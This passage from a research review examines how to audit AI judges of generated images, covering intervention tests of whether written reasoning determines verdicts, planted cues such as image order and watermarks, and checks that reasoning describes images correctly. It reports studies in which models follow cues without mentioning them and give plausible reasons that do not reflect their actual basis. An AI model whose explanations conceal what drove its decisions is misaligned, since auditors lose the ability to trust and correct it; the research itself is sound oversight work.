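| Critiques shuffled between examples | 68.3 | 59.2 |
| Critiques written without the assigned score | 84.0 | 68.2 |
| Critiques written with the assigned score | 85.1 | 69.3 |

Captions that only describe the images and the edit gave about half of the full gain on both benchmarks, so a good part of the benefit comes from learning to describe what the images show. Critiques added the rest, and most of that extra gain remained when GPT-5 was not given the score to justify. Shuffled critiques seriously hurt performance, so adding just any text does not help.

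This is fairly good evidence that training on written reasons can improve a judge that never writes them. But a critique also conveys GPT-5's opinion of the edit, and training on that opinion as a bare number would show how much the text adds. GPT-5's opinions alone probably don't explain the gain, because GPT-5 scored 75.5 percent as a judge on EditReward-Bench, below the model trained without any text.

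### The choice for a developer

If a developer needs scores for millions of images, or wants to train the generator on the gradient of the score, the evidence favours a student model that gives scores without written reasoning. On Jin and colleagues' test set, such a student is one point less accurate than its teacher and more accurate than every judge of its size that writes out its reasoning. The case for keeping the written reasoning is stronger when someone will read it, for example to settle a dispute over a rating, or when another model needs the text to correct an image.

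If a judge is deployed without its written reasoning, an auditor sees only a score, such as 3.8, and has no reasons to check. This loss matters less if the reasoning didn't influence the score, and a score alone can't mislead anyone with a plausible explanation. But even reasoning that didn't influence the score can reveal a mistake. For example, if an image shows three cups and the judge writes that there are four, the auditor knows to test whether it can count.

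Running the teacher on a sample of the student's images would recover some of this. The two models have similar accuracy but could disagree on as many as 22 percent of pairs if they never err on the same pair, so the auditor should first check that they agree on the image being audited. Even when they agree, the teacher's trace only suggests what the student may have responded to.

Yang and colleagues keep the part of their model that writes critiques and can switch it on for diagnosis. The critiques probably contain some true observations, since they come from the same network as the score and Yang and colleagues used them to improve edited images. However, the critiques have no effect on the score, so they fail the test of reliance by design.

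In *Reason Only When Needed* (2026), a study of text models, the judge produces several answers in parallel and writes out long reasoning only if they disagree. This saves time on easy cases and leaves written reasoning for many of the hard ones. But it leaves none for the errors an auditor most needs to find, which are those the judge makes consistently, for instance because it always favours longer answers.

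Auditors can also test a judge that produces no reasoning trace by changing its input. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, keep the image fixed and change the prompt. A judge that can count should give an image of three red cups a higher score for "three red cups" than for "four red cups". They applied this test to HPSv3, a scalar reward model, and to the VLM its developers trained it from. Training on human preferences raised accuracy on ImageReward pairs from 56.6 to 66.8 percent. But accuracy fell from 83.4 to 66.9 percent on Winoground, which tests whether a model can tell apart captions that arrange the same things differently, and where guessing gives 50 percent. It also fell from 70.5 to 62.7 percent on one of the two counting tests.

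Preference accuracy alone would not have shown this decline. The test shows what a judge generally fails to detect, but an auditor who wants to know why a particular image scored 3.8 would have to guess at possible causes and try them one by one.

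## Testing whether the reasoning determines the verdict

When a judge writes out its reasoning, an auditor can edit that reasoning and see whether the verdict changes. The judge writes its reasoning about a pair of images, the auditor stops it before the verdict and edits the text, and the judge continues from the edited version. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) traces the approach to Lanham and colleagues, who used it on text models in 2023.

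### Five interventions

Suppose a judge writes that image A has three red cups and image B has four, and then picks A. An auditor can intervene in five ways:

| Intervention | If the verdict changes | If the verdict stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the trace | The judge needed some text before the verdict, though not necessarily this text. | The judge can reach the verdict without the trace, but it may still follow a trace when there is one. |
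| Cut the trace short | The missing part mattered, or the judge is now guessing. | The judge did not need the missing part. |
| Substitute a trace from another case | The judge responds to the text, perhaps only to a winner named in it. | The verdict probably comes from the images. |
| Reverse one claim, so that A has four cups and B three | The verdict depends on that claim. | The claim is irrelevant, other reasons suffice, or the judge noticed the error. |
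| Alter an image and keep the trace | The images affect the verdict without going through the trace. | The trace settles the verdict, or the altered feature doesn't matter to the judge. |

Each test needs a control in which the judge continues from its own unedited trace, because verdicts can change by chance. When Huang, Song and Chen (2026) asked five judges of edited images the same questions again in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, the judges reversed 1.0 to 10.5 percent of their choices. Recording the probability of each verdict also helps. If reversing a claim lowers the probability of A from 0.95 to 0.55, the claim matters even though the judge still picks A.

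Researchers seem to have run only the removal test on judges of generated images. The evidence on the other four tests comes from text models and visual question answering.

### The "I have finished thinking" test

Gambashidze and colleagues ran the removal test on two of their judges, one trained with the listener's reward and one without it. They replaced each trace with the sentence "I have finished thinking." and kept everything else the same. They used the 5,139 pairs on which people agreed most, each with at least 20 human votes. The table shows accuracy in percent.

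| Judge | With its own reasoning | With the fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the listener | 72 | 73 |
| Trained with the listener | 76 | 70 |

The plain judge did no worse without its reasoning, which surprised Gambashidze and colleagues. Similarly, UnifiedReward-Think kept most of its accuracy when it skipped its reasoning. The listener-trained judge, however, lost six points without its reasoning.

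Each figure has a margin of about 1.2 points. For an accuracy of 72 percent on 5,139 pairs, the 95 percent margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.72 \times 0.28}{5139}} \approx 0.012$$

If the two figures for a judge came from separate samples, the margin on their difference would be $\sqrt{1.2^2 + 1.2^2}$, or about 1.7 points. The six-point drop is well outside that margin, and the one-point rise is within it.

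But the samples were not separate. Each judge saw the same pairs twice, so a paired test would be more informative. McNemar's test ignores every pair on which the judge is right both times or wrong both times. If $b$ is the number of pairs it gets right only with its reasoning, and $c$ the number it gets right only without, the test computes

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

If removing the reasoning made no difference to accuracy, the statistic would exceed 3.84 less than 5 percent of the time. A one-point gap is about 51 pairs. If removal changed 5 percent of the plain judge's verdicts, or 257 pairs, the statistic would be 51²/257 = 10.1, and the judge would be significantly more accurate without its reasoning. If removal changed 40 percent of the verdicts, the statistic would be only 1.3, and the gap could easily be noise. The drop for the listener-trained judge is significant in either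 case.

Because only two verdicts are possible, $b + c$ counts the verdicts that changed. Gambashidze and colleagues report only accuracies, so the share that changed can only be placed within a very wide range, as with UnifiedReward-Think. Removal changed between 1 and 55 percent of the plain judge's verdicts and between 6 and 54 percent of the listener-trained judge's.

Many labels can change with little effect on overall agreement with humans, because the changes can cancel out. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026), a study of judges that label sentences, found that attaching an image changed about 15 percent of the labels. Agreement with the human majority was 54.4 percent without an image, 53.7 percent with a relevant image and 54.7 percent with a misleading one.

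Gambashidze and colleagues conclude that the listener pushes the judge to rely more on its traces. That is the most natural reading, but not the only one. The listener-trained judge is four points better than the plain one when both reason, and three points worse when neither does. The worse result without reasoning could mean that training moved some of the judging into the trace. It could also mean that this judge performs badly with the fixed sentence used in the test, which it never saw in training, although the plain judge performed well enough with the same sentence. Repeating the test with other fixed sentences, and with irrelevant text as long as a normal trace, would help to separate these explanations. The longer text would also show whether the judge benefits from the trace's content or only from the extra computation that writing it allows.

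### Why removal is not enough

The plain judge's result shows that the judge doesn't need a trace to reach its usual accuracy. When there is a trace, it may still affect the verdict, and an error in it could lead the judge to a wrong verdict that it would otherwise have avoided.

Removing a model's reasoning can lower its accuracy much less than inserting a wrong rationale. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) trained a text model to choose the better of two actions in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, and tested it on 400 choices. Removing the model's reasoning lowered accuracy from 86.50 to 80.75 percent, while inserting a plausible but wrong rationale lowered it to 50.75 percent. Removal alone would have suggested that the reasoning contributed only about six points to accuracy.

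In the same test, the model before this training followed the wrong rationale 81.75 percent of the time and chose correctly only 2.25 percent of the time. The trained model followed the wrong rationale 28.25 percent of the time. The untrained model scores higher on reliance because its choices usually follow the text, but a judge should not accept every argument it is given. Some resistance to a false rationale is a sign that the judge is still checking the text against the evidence.

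### Shortened and borrowed traces

An auditor can see when a judge settles on a verdict by cutting its reasoning trace at several points, as Yu and colleagues did with a text model. For an image judge, the auditor could cut the trace after each sentence and ask for a verdict every time. If the verdict is already A before the judge has counted the cups in either image, the count probably had little effect on it.

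If the verdict changes when the reasoning is cut short, the result is harder to interpret. According to *CRoS* (2026), a study of text models, truncation tests don't separate the influence of the reasoning from the loss of the information that the cut removes. When such tests served as training rewards, models put less useful information in their reasoning, which made the final answer closer to a guess and so more likely to change after a cut. An auditor who counts changed verdicts could therefore conclude that an erratic judge relies heavily on its reasoning. Running each shortened trace several times would show whether the judge is guessing.

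Substituting a whole trace avoids this problem but creates another, because most traces name a winner. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, measured how much this matters in visual question answering. They gave the VLM Qwen2.5-VL-7B questions about recoloured photographs, along with a text hint and marks on the image that both endorsed a wrong answer. The model then had to answer after reading different pieces of text:

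| Text placed before the answer | Correct answers out of 50 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| The model's reasoning from the misleading version | 3 |
| The model's reasoning from the version without hints or marks | 30 |
| Only the answer from that version | 38 |
| The reasoning from that version with the answer taken out | 1 |

Replacing the misled reasoning with the clean reasoning raised the score from 3 to 30. Supplying only the answer raised it further, and supplying the reasoning without the answer barely changed it, so the gain doesn't show that the model relied on the rest of the reasoning. The model adopted the bare answer in all 50 cases, even when it was wrong. Rahimiakbar and colleagues point out that the text left after removing the answer was mostly generic, so the result doesn't show that specific observations about an image would be useless. Because a model may copy any answer it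 finds in the reasoning, an auditor who swaps an image judge's traces should first delete the verdict and anything that reveals it, including total scores and lines that name a winner for each aspect.

The source of the substitute trace also matters, because a judge looking at cups may change its verdict out of confusion if it receives a trace about two castles. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, found something similar when 14 VLMs judged answers to questions about images. They varied an explanation attached to the answer, not the judge's own trace. When the explanation came from a different question, the judges rejected correct answers 30.7 points more often, evidently treating the mismatch as evidence against the answer.

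Explanations that argued for the answer had the opposite effect, making the judges less likely to reject wrong answers. The judges rejected 42.4 percent of wrong answers without an explanation and 29.7 percent with a plain justification, although they had the image in both cases. Generic text with no specific content slightly raised the rejection rate. Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they had an explanation. The justifications lowered overall accuracy by less than two points, because the judges also accepted more correct answers, so accuracy figures would mostly hide this influence too.

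For a pairwise image judge, a better substitute is a trace about the same two images that argues for the other one. The auditor could sample several traces from the judge for each pair and pick one favouring each image. This only works for pairs on which the judge's verdict varies between samples, and the trace's influence on the verdict is likely to look larger than usual for those pairs. For the remaining pairs, another model would have to write the opposing trace, and its style may differ from the judge's own.

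### Altering the text or the picture

Liu and colleagues changed the text and the visual parts of a trace separately. They studied DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two VLMs that answer questions about detailed images but are not judges of generated images. While reasoning, these models can zoom in on part of the image, and the enlarged crop becomes part of the trace.

Liu and colleagues altered the text by having GPT-4o insert one mistake about the subject of the question, such as the wrong colour, and repeat it wherever the subject came up. They altered the visual part by replacing the crop with a different region of the same image that barely overlapped the original. In each case they kept the other part fixed and measured the change in accuracy. The table gives that change in percentage points on three benchmarks that require finding small details. Liu and colleagues trained the third model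 using a version of Pixel-Reasoner's approach with an extra reward for crops that are small but sufficient to answer the question.

| Model | Part altered | V* Bench | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | Text | −13.09 | −13.25 | −9.00 |
| DeepEyes | Crop | −1.05 | −0.75 | +0.12 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | Text | −8.20 | −4.51 | −3.16 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | Crop | −1.64 | −0.14 | −0.55 |
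| With the reward for crops | Text | −17.80 | −17.80 | −16.88 |
| With the reward for crops | Crop | −3.66 | −0.63 | −1.66 |

Every change to the text lowered accuracy significantly, but for DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, no change to the crops did. Liu and colleagues conclude that these models largely ignore the visual evidence in their traces. They blame training rewards that encouraged the models to produce crops regardless of what the crops showed.

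The McNemar's test result shows the value of comparing answers to the same questions in pairs. For the model with the extra reward, the wrong crops lower accuracy on V* Bench by 3.66 points, which is seven of its 191 questions. The reported p-value of 0.0156 is exactly what the test gives when seven answers change from right to wrong and none change from wrong to right (2 × ½⁷). If the model's accuracy were around 85 percent, an unpaired comparison would have a margin of error of about seven points, too wide to detect the effect.

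The contrast between text and crops is probably weaker than it appears in the table. Many of the original crops were poor: GPT-4o judged that they supported the answer in only 50 percent of DeepEyes' cases on V* Bench and 26 percent of Pixel-Reasoner's. Replacing one useless crop with another shouldn't change much. The models could also still consult the full image. And because the text stayed fixed, it could preserve what the original crop had shown. For example, if the model wrote that the cart was green after seeing the crop, it can still answer "green" once the crop is gone.

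The comparison unfairly favored the changes to the text. GPT-4o had to take the wrong value from the answer options and use it throughout, so the altered trace also stated a wrong answer. Rahimiakbar and colleagues' results suggest that a wrong answer stated in the trace can be enough to change many answers.

The same design would work on most image judges, even though they don't crop images. An auditor could keep a trace that says image B has four cups and replace B with an otherwise identical image that has three. If the judge still prefers A, it is relying on its text, at least on this point. If the verdict changes, the judge is also using the images directly, so the trace is not the whole basis for its decision. PARROT's derivation doesn't establish which is true of RationalRewards, but this test could.

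### Planted biases

Even when a judge relies on its trace, the trace can omit what shaped it. For example, a judge that favours whichever image comes first may list that image's strengths and base its verdict on the list without mentioning the order.

Researchers test whether the reasoning determines the verdict by adding a cue unrelated to quality, then measuring how often it changes the verdict and how often the judge's stated reasons mention it. The use of this method on AI judges comes from work on text. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labelled answers as new or old, or as written by a person or a language model. The judges favoured answers labelled as new or as written by a person, but none of their justifications named the label as a reason in any condition. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) likewise found that text judges rarely mentioned the dates that shifted their verdicts.

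Two studies have planted cues for VLM judges of generated or edited images. *Fooling the LVLM Judges* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) had eight VLMs score how well images matched their prompts, before and after altering the images. Writing the prompt across images of indoor scenes raised GPT-4o's average score from 1.14 to 1.64, and drawing boxes around the objects raised it to 2.05. Asking for reasoning did not stop the alterations from changing scores. The written prompt raised GPT-4.1-mini's scores by 5.8 percent when it scored without reasoning first and by 6.0 percent when it reasoned first. Black borders had less effect with reasoning (7.4 percent instead of 10.4), but boxes, which lowered scores by 1.0 percent without reasoning, raised them by 4.1 percent with it.

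Huang and colleagues tested 13 cues on judges of edited images, including watermarks, captions and a false claim that most evaluators had liked the edit. They used people and other models to check that the cues left the quality of the edit unchanged, which Hwang and colleagues had not done, and they compared each effect with the judge's normal variation. A watermark changed GPT-5.5's ratings by about 0.7 to 0.8 points on a ten-point scale, but asking again changed them by 0.9 to 1.0. For Qwen3.5, the watermark changed ratings by 0.5 to 0.7 points, roughly twice the normal variation. The false majority claim raised the ratings of all five judges. Image order had the largest effect, and swapping two edits reversed up to 60.9 percent of choices.

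Neither study reports how often the judges mentioned the cue in their written reasons. Huang and colleagues show examples of judges commenting on a watermark or a similar feature, but no published study seems to have measured how often judges of generated images do this.

The closest evidence comes from another part of Rahimiakbar and colleagues' study, on visual question answering. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B for the colour of a polygon in 50 scenes that it had answered correctly without any cue. When marks on the image indicated a wrong colour, the model chose that colour in 44 scenes, and in 40 of them its explanation didn't mention the marks. When a text hint indicated the same wrong colour as the marks, the model chose it more often, in 49 scenes, but its explanations also mentioned a cue more often. Of those 49 explanations, 35 mentioned only the text hint, eight mentioned the marks, and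 six mentioned neither.

The rates differ widely between models and tasks. With both cues present, GPT-6 Luna followed them on 19 of 22 questions about visual style and similarity and never mentioned them. It followed them on none of the 48 questions about recoloured photographs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them on 20 of 42 polygon questions and acknowledged them every time. A language model labelled whether each response mentioned the cues, and its labels agreed with those of human annotators on 112 of 113 judgments.

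An explanation sometimes shows signs of influence from a cue it does not mention. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) describes VLM explanations that build towards one answer and then abruptly switch to the one the cue favours, without giving a reason. Unmentioned cues could also cause the kind of contradictions that Gambashidze and colleagues counted in image judges, although they did not test for this.

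Image order would be a good cue for a first test on image judges, because swapping two images cannot change their quality. A researcher could collect the pairs for which the swap reverses the verdict and count how many reasoning traces mention the order. To find out how the order affects the verdict, the researcher could then take a trace written for one order, remove its verdict, correct the labels A and B, and have the judge decide from that trace with the images in the other order. If the judge still picks the image that the trace favours, the order influenced the verdict through the trace. If it picks whichever image now comes first, the order influenced the verdict directly and the trace had little effect.

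## Testing whether the reasoning describes the image correctly

A judge's reasoning can determine its verdict and still be false. For example, if every cup in image B is red, the claim that one is blue could pass both PARROT's filter and a test of whether the verdict depends on the reasoning. Catching the error requires comparing the text with the picture.

### Checking one claim at a time

Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, describe a procedure for doing this with VLMs that answer questions about images. A second VLM, the checker, first writes its own description of the image. It then goes through the reasoning sentence by sentence. It labels a sentence as perception if it describes the image, and as reasoning if it draws a conclusion from earlier statements. Finally, it marks each perception sentence as true or false of the image. Reasoning sentences get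 no such mark, since "so A is better" isn't something anyone can see in a picture. The result is the unfaithful perception rate:

$$\text{UPR} = \frac{\text{false perception sentences}}{\text{all perception sentences}}$$

UPR is the share of perception sentences that are false. In one example, a model must decide which of two drawn solutions contains more solute. It writes that solution A has five particles and solution B has four, and concludes that A has more. The two particle counts are perception sentences, and one of them is false, so the UPR is 50 percent.

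The same procedure would work for a judge of generated images, but the result depends on how the checker divides the text. Suppose the trace reads, "Image A has three red cups. Image B has four cups, and one of them is blue. The prompt asks for three, so A is better." Two of these sentences describe the images, and one of the two is partly false, which gives an error rate of 50 percent. If the checker splits those sentences into single claims, there are four (A has three cups, they are red, B has four cups, one is blue), and only one is false, which gives 25 percent. Rates from two studies are therefore comparable only if both divided the text the same way. With a pair of images, the checker also has to track which image each claim refers to, because a judge can attribute a true observation to the wrong one.

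Uppaal and colleagues compute the rate of false perception sentences over a whole dataset, which gives long traces more weight. If one trace has ten true perception sentences and another has two false ones, the combined rate is 2/12, or 17 percent, whereas the average of the two traces' rates is 50 percent.

They applied the method to ThinkLite-VL, a 7-billion-parameter VLM trained with GRPO on mathematics, and found no simple relation between true descriptions and correct answers. The figures are percentages.

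| Benchmark | False perception sentences | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| MMEvalPro | 13.4 | 78.7 |
| HallusionBench | 22.0 | 55.3 |
| MMVP | 8.4 | 35.0 |

The checker rated the model's image descriptions most accurate on MMVP, the benchmark where the model got the fewest answers right. The model may have described those images correctly and then drawn the wrong conclusion. But MMVP comes from a paper on the visual shortcomings of VLMs, and the checker is also a VLM, so it may have missed the kind of errors MMVP was designed to expose.

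A trace can also contain few false claims and still not be useful. *Explainable AI-Generated Image Detection RewardBench* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a VLM that classified a street scene as a real photograph because it contained vehicles, pedestrians and buildings. The scene did contain them, but a generated image can too. Another VLM's output described a game controller's shape as realistic but didn't mention that its buttons were missing. Checking each claim would find nothing false in either explanation. To detect omissions, the checker would need a list of what the trace should have mentioned.

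### Grounding, consistency and sensitivity

Lee and colleagues' study of persuasive images measures grounding and two other properties in the same models, before and after training. Each AI-generated image comes with a message such as "Make coffee at home". Four people rated each image, and the researchers kept only images on which at least 75 percent of the resulting votes agreed. This left an average of 823 examples for training and 206 for testing, with different messages in each set.

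They compared three versions of four small VLMs. The untrained version was prompted to give its reasons before its decision. The answer-rewarded version was trained using GRPO, with rewards for correct decisions. The rationale-trained version was trained to reproduce rationales from a larger model of the same family, which had been given the correct label.

For grounding, GPT-6 Astra looked at the image and decided whether it supported the rationale's main claims. This is a single yes or no for the whole rationale, so one false central claim is enough to fail it. For consistency, which corresponds to sufficiency, GPT-5 read the rationale without the image and inferred the decision. For sensitivity, GPT-5 wrote an instruction to weaken the visual evidence that the rationale cited, and an image-editing model carried it out. The rationale counts as sensitive if the model then becomes less confident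 in its original decision $\hat{y}$:

$$\log P(\hat{y} \mid I, m) - \log P(\hat{y} \mid I', m) > 0$$

$I$ is the original image, $I'$ is the edited image and $m$ is the message. The table shows percentages averaged over the four models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on persuasive images and the accuracy on unpersuasive images, so random guessing scores 50% on average.

| Version | Balanced accuracy | Grounding | Consistency | Sensitivity |
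|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 56.5 | 61.5 | 90.3 | 75.1 |
| Answer-rewarded | 65.8 | 67.6 | 91.8 | 59.2 |
| Rationale-trained | 74.5 | 79.3 | 99.1 | 65.7 |

Models trained on rationales made the most accurate decisions and, on average, had the best grounding and consistency, but the untrained models were the most sensitive to the evidence they cited. A single "faithfulness" score would hide this difference. The gain in consistency is the least surprising, since the teachers wrote each rationale to fit a label they already knew.

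The averages also hide large differences between models:

| Model | Grounding: untrained | Answer-rewarded | Rationale-trained | Sensitivity: untrained | Answer-rewarded | Rationale-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.8 | 86.8 | 81.9 | 82.1 | 68.9 | 70.0 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 67.0 | 73.7 | 73.6 | 75.4 | 53.8 | 66.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 52.4 | 53.9 | 80.4 | 63.4 | 56.4 | 69.3 |
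| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 57.7 | 56.1 | 81.3 | 79.5 | 57.7 | 57.2 |

On Qwen, the answer-rewarded version had the best grounding, and on Phi it matched the rationale-trained one. Rationale training led on average because of its results on Gemma and LLaVA. Gemma is an exception on sensitivity, because its rationale-trained version scored higher than the untrained one, although Lee and colleagues write in their appendix that the untrained version led on all four models.

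A model rewarded for correct answers can still describe images incorrectly. One image for the message "Prepare for national emergencies" shows a uniformed person holding a box with a red cross. A model trained with this reward called the box a gift box, but correctly decided that the image was unpersuasive. In the same setting, 27 of the model's 31 ungrounded rationales accompanied correct decisions.

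However, these results may not carry over to judges such as UnifiedReward-Think. Training updated the answer-rewarded models only on the words of the decision, so their rationales changed only as a side effect. Judges are usually trained with GRPO on the whole text. Lee and colleagues also trained models this way, but left them out of the comparison of rationales because their decisions were less accurate.

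### Why the untrained models were the most sensitive

Lee and colleagues suggest that teacher rationales mention minor visual details along with decisive ones. A student that learns to do the same will sometimes cite a detail that hardly affects its decision, so editing that detail changes little.

Another possible reason is that the untrained models often treated any object related to the message as proof that the image was persuasive. For the message "Make coffee at home", one model cited the coffee machine in the picture and called the image persuasive, though people had not. A model that decides this way is very sensitive to an edit that removes the coffee machine. This shortcut appeared in 65 percent of Phi's rationales for "persuasive" decisions before training and 26 percent after. Gemma, the exception on sensitivity, used it in under 2 percent of such rationales before training.

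The control experiments also narrow the sensitivity gap between untrained and rationale-trained models. Any edit can shift a model's confidence, so the researchers tried visible edits that were meant to leave the image equally persuasive. These lowered confidence 54.4 percent of the time in the untrained models, 46.2 percent in the answer-rewarded models and 46.7 percent in the rationale-trained ones. Subtracting these figures from the sensitivity scores leaves 20.7, 13.0 and 19.0 points, respectively. The untrained version still leads on three of the four models, but its average lead over rationale training shrinks from 9.4 points to 1.7. Much of the apparent trade-off between grounding and sensitivity may therefore come from untrained models reacting more to edits of any kind.

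Even a model that agreed perfectly with people would also score below 100 percent on sensitivity. People who compared the original and edited images judged that 74.9 percent of the edits had shifted persuasiveness in the intended direction, and the model's confidence would not be expected to fall after the other 25.1 percent.

### True reasons for wrong decisions

In this study, a grounded and consistent rationale gave an auditor almost no evidence that the decision was correct. After training on rationales, the models produced such a rationale for an average of 79 percent of their correct decisions and 77 percent of their incorrect ones. Before training, the figures were 58 and 51 percent. Training therefore improved the rationales for incorrect decisions as well as correct ones.

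This is partly due to the task. A judge can argue that a picture of a clean kitchen is persuasive, or that it isn't, using only true statements. When a prompt asks for three cups, a correct count nearly settles whether the image follows the prompt, so grounding should be more informative about prompt adherence than about aesthetics.

On 246 images where people's votes split evenly, the rationale-trained Qwen model's grounding was 87.2 percent, compared with 86.0 on the ordinary test images, and its consistency was 98.0 percent, compared with 99.5. But its sensitivity fell from 74.6 to 51.9 percent, close to what irrelevant edits produced. The model still wrote mostly true and coherent reasons for these images, but the evidence it cited barely affected its decisions. This result comes from a single training run, though Gemma showed the same pattern.

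Training on more accurate rationales didn't reliably improve decisions either. GPT-5 checked and rewrote faulty teacher rationales until their visual claims matched the images. Training on the corrected text raised the student models' accuracy by 0.8 points for Phi and 0.5 for Gemma, but lowered it by 1.3 for Qwen and 1.6 for LLaVA. In one rationale for an unpersuasive image, the corrections added dirty windows and cleaning supplies that the original had overlooked, which was accurate but made the case against the image less clear.

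Lee and colleagues also trained models on the labels without rationales, a control missing from the PARROT comparisons. These models reached an average balanced accuracy of 73.3 percent, against 74.5 percent with rationales, so learning to write reasons raised accuracy only slightly on this task. However, the label-only models were a poor source of reasons, losing 5.5 to 9.4 points when asked to explain themselves before answering.

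### How far to trust the checker

Both studies use a VLM to check the text, but VLMs also misread images. Uppaal and colleagues tested their checkers on 300 responses that two of the researchers had also annotated. They measured agreement by intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly, and regard values above 0.6 as acceptable.

| Checker | Number of perception sentences | Number of false sentences |
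|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.93 | 0.69 |

The stronger checkers separate perception from reasoning almost as people do, but they are clearly worse at telling true sentences from false ones. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement on false sentences was 0.73 for questions from a mathematics benchmark but only 0.56 for those from a science benchmark. Asking it to describe the image first helped a little, but asking it to justify each label did not.

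Even these figures overstate agreement, because the raters compared only the number of false sentences in each response. If a person marks only the second sentence as false and the checker marks only the fourth, they count as agreeing perfectly. These counts are good enough for estimating an overall rate, but they don't show an auditor which claim to distrust.

Lee and colleagues had more trouble finding a usable checker. GPT-5 with a simple instruction barely agreed with people beyond chance. One of its errors was to accept "security personnel" as a description of people in ordinary clothes with identification badges. Having GPT-5 split each rationale into separate facts and check them one by one was no better overall, because it rejected too many reasonable interpretations. Agreement improved only when the team rewrote the guidelines, added five worked examples and switched to GPT-6 Astra.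 They then compared this checker with the majority vote of three people on 300 new rationales:

| | People accepted | People rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Checker accepted | 238 | 9 |
| Checker rejected | 33 | 20 |

The checker agreed with people on 258 of the 300, or 86 percent. That sounds good, but a checker that accepted everything would have agreed on 271. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the agreement with what chance would produce given how often each side accepts, here 76.1 percent:

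$$\kappa = \frac{0.860 - 0.761}{1 - 0.761} \approx 0.41$$

A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Lee and colleagues recommend the checker as a conservative screening tool because people also accepted 96.4 percent of the rationales it accepted. But people accepted 90.3 percent of all the rationales, so the screening helps only modestly. The checker rejected 20 of the 29 rationales that people rejected. But people had accepted 33 of the 53 rationales it rejected, so a rejection is only a reason to look at the image again.

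Imperfect checkers can still support comparisons between models. Suppose a checker accepts a share $h$ of the grounded rationales and a share $f$ of the ungrounded ones. If the true share of grounded rationales is $p$, the measured share $g$ is $ph + (1-p)f$, so

$$p = \frac{g - f}{h - f}$$

In the researchers' first validation sample, $h$ was 0.853 and $f$ was 0.25. At these rates, measured grounding of 61.5 percent for the untrained models corresponds to a true value of about 61 percent, and 79.3 percent for the rationale-trained models corresponds to about 90 percent. The checker's errors would then have made the two versions look more alike than they are. However, this sample consisted of rationales from the teachers, and the checker may make different errors on text from smaller or untrained models.

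A further problem arises when closely related models flag the errors and grade the corrected text. In a study by Uppaal and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged false sentences, ThinkLite-VL rewrote them, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored the result. On HallusionBench, the rate of false perception sentences fell from 22.0 to 7.9 percent. The two Claude models flagged almost exactly the same sentences, so part of this drop may only mean that the new text passed both models' checks. The accuracy of the final answers, which doesn't depend on either Claude model's judgment, rose from 55.3 to 64.3 percent, so at least some of the corrections were probably real. On MMVP, the rate fell from 8.4 to 1.7 percent when Claude flagged the errors, but only to 6.5 percent when ThinkLite-VL had to find its own. Small models check their own descriptions poorly, which is a problem for any training reward that relies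 on self-checking.

### Explanations that people prefer

XAIGID-RewardBench, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, tests how well VLMs judge explanations of whether an image is AI-generated. It contains about 3,000 items, each with an image and two explanations. Half the images are photographs and the rest come from ten generators. Seven VLMs wrote the explanations, and annotators decided which explanation in each pair was better, or whether both were equally good or both were bad. The same seven VLMs served as judges.

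On items where people had named a winner, the best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 88.76 percent of the time. Two people who annotated the same 100 items agreed 98.3 percent of the time when both named a winner. Yang and colleagues conclude that VLMs are still visibly behind people. But the gap is confined to items with a clear winner. With all four options included, the two people agreed on only 68.0 percent of items, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was 68.35 percent.

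The score of 88.76 percent may also leave out some difficult items. People named a winner in 2,628 of the roughly 3,000 items. If the judge got 88.76 percent of those right, they alone would give it an accuracy of about 78 percent over all items, well above 68.35 percent. The two scores are consistent if the higher one also excludes items on which the judge declined to name a winner.

A larger concern is what the annotators were rewarding. The table shows how often, in percent, four of the VLMs correctly identified images as real or generated and how often their explanations won.

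| Author of the explanation | Correct about the image | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.3 | 33.1 |
| o3 | 88.9 | 52.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 94.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.5 | 89.6 |

GPT-4o gave the right answer most often but lost two-thirds of its comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed over 40 percent of the generated images, yet people preferred its explanations almost every time. Annotators were told to look beyond the one-word answer and consider logic, relevance and insight as well as invented details. The two Gemini models' explanations won 1,568 of the 2,628 items with a winner, so a judge could score well merely by recognizing their long, detailed style. A high score shows that a VLM can predict which explanation people will find better argued, but it is weak evidence that the VLM can tell whether a particular claim about an image is true.

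The seven VLMs on this benchmark are also no longer the strongest available. Lee and colleagues' more recent test of GPT-6 Astra measures grounding directly, and even that model missed 9 of the 29 ungrounded rationales.

### What preference training does to visual understanding

A judge can only describe an image correctly if it can recognize what the image shows. Su and colleagues ran their test with one image and two prompts on several popular reward models that write no reasoning traces, and some scored close to chance. On WhatsUp, a test of objects' relative positions, ImageReward scored 52.0 percent, PickScore 50.6 and HPSv2 50.0.

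HPSv3 did better, but on most of the tests it was worse than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the VLM it started from. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | HPSv3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
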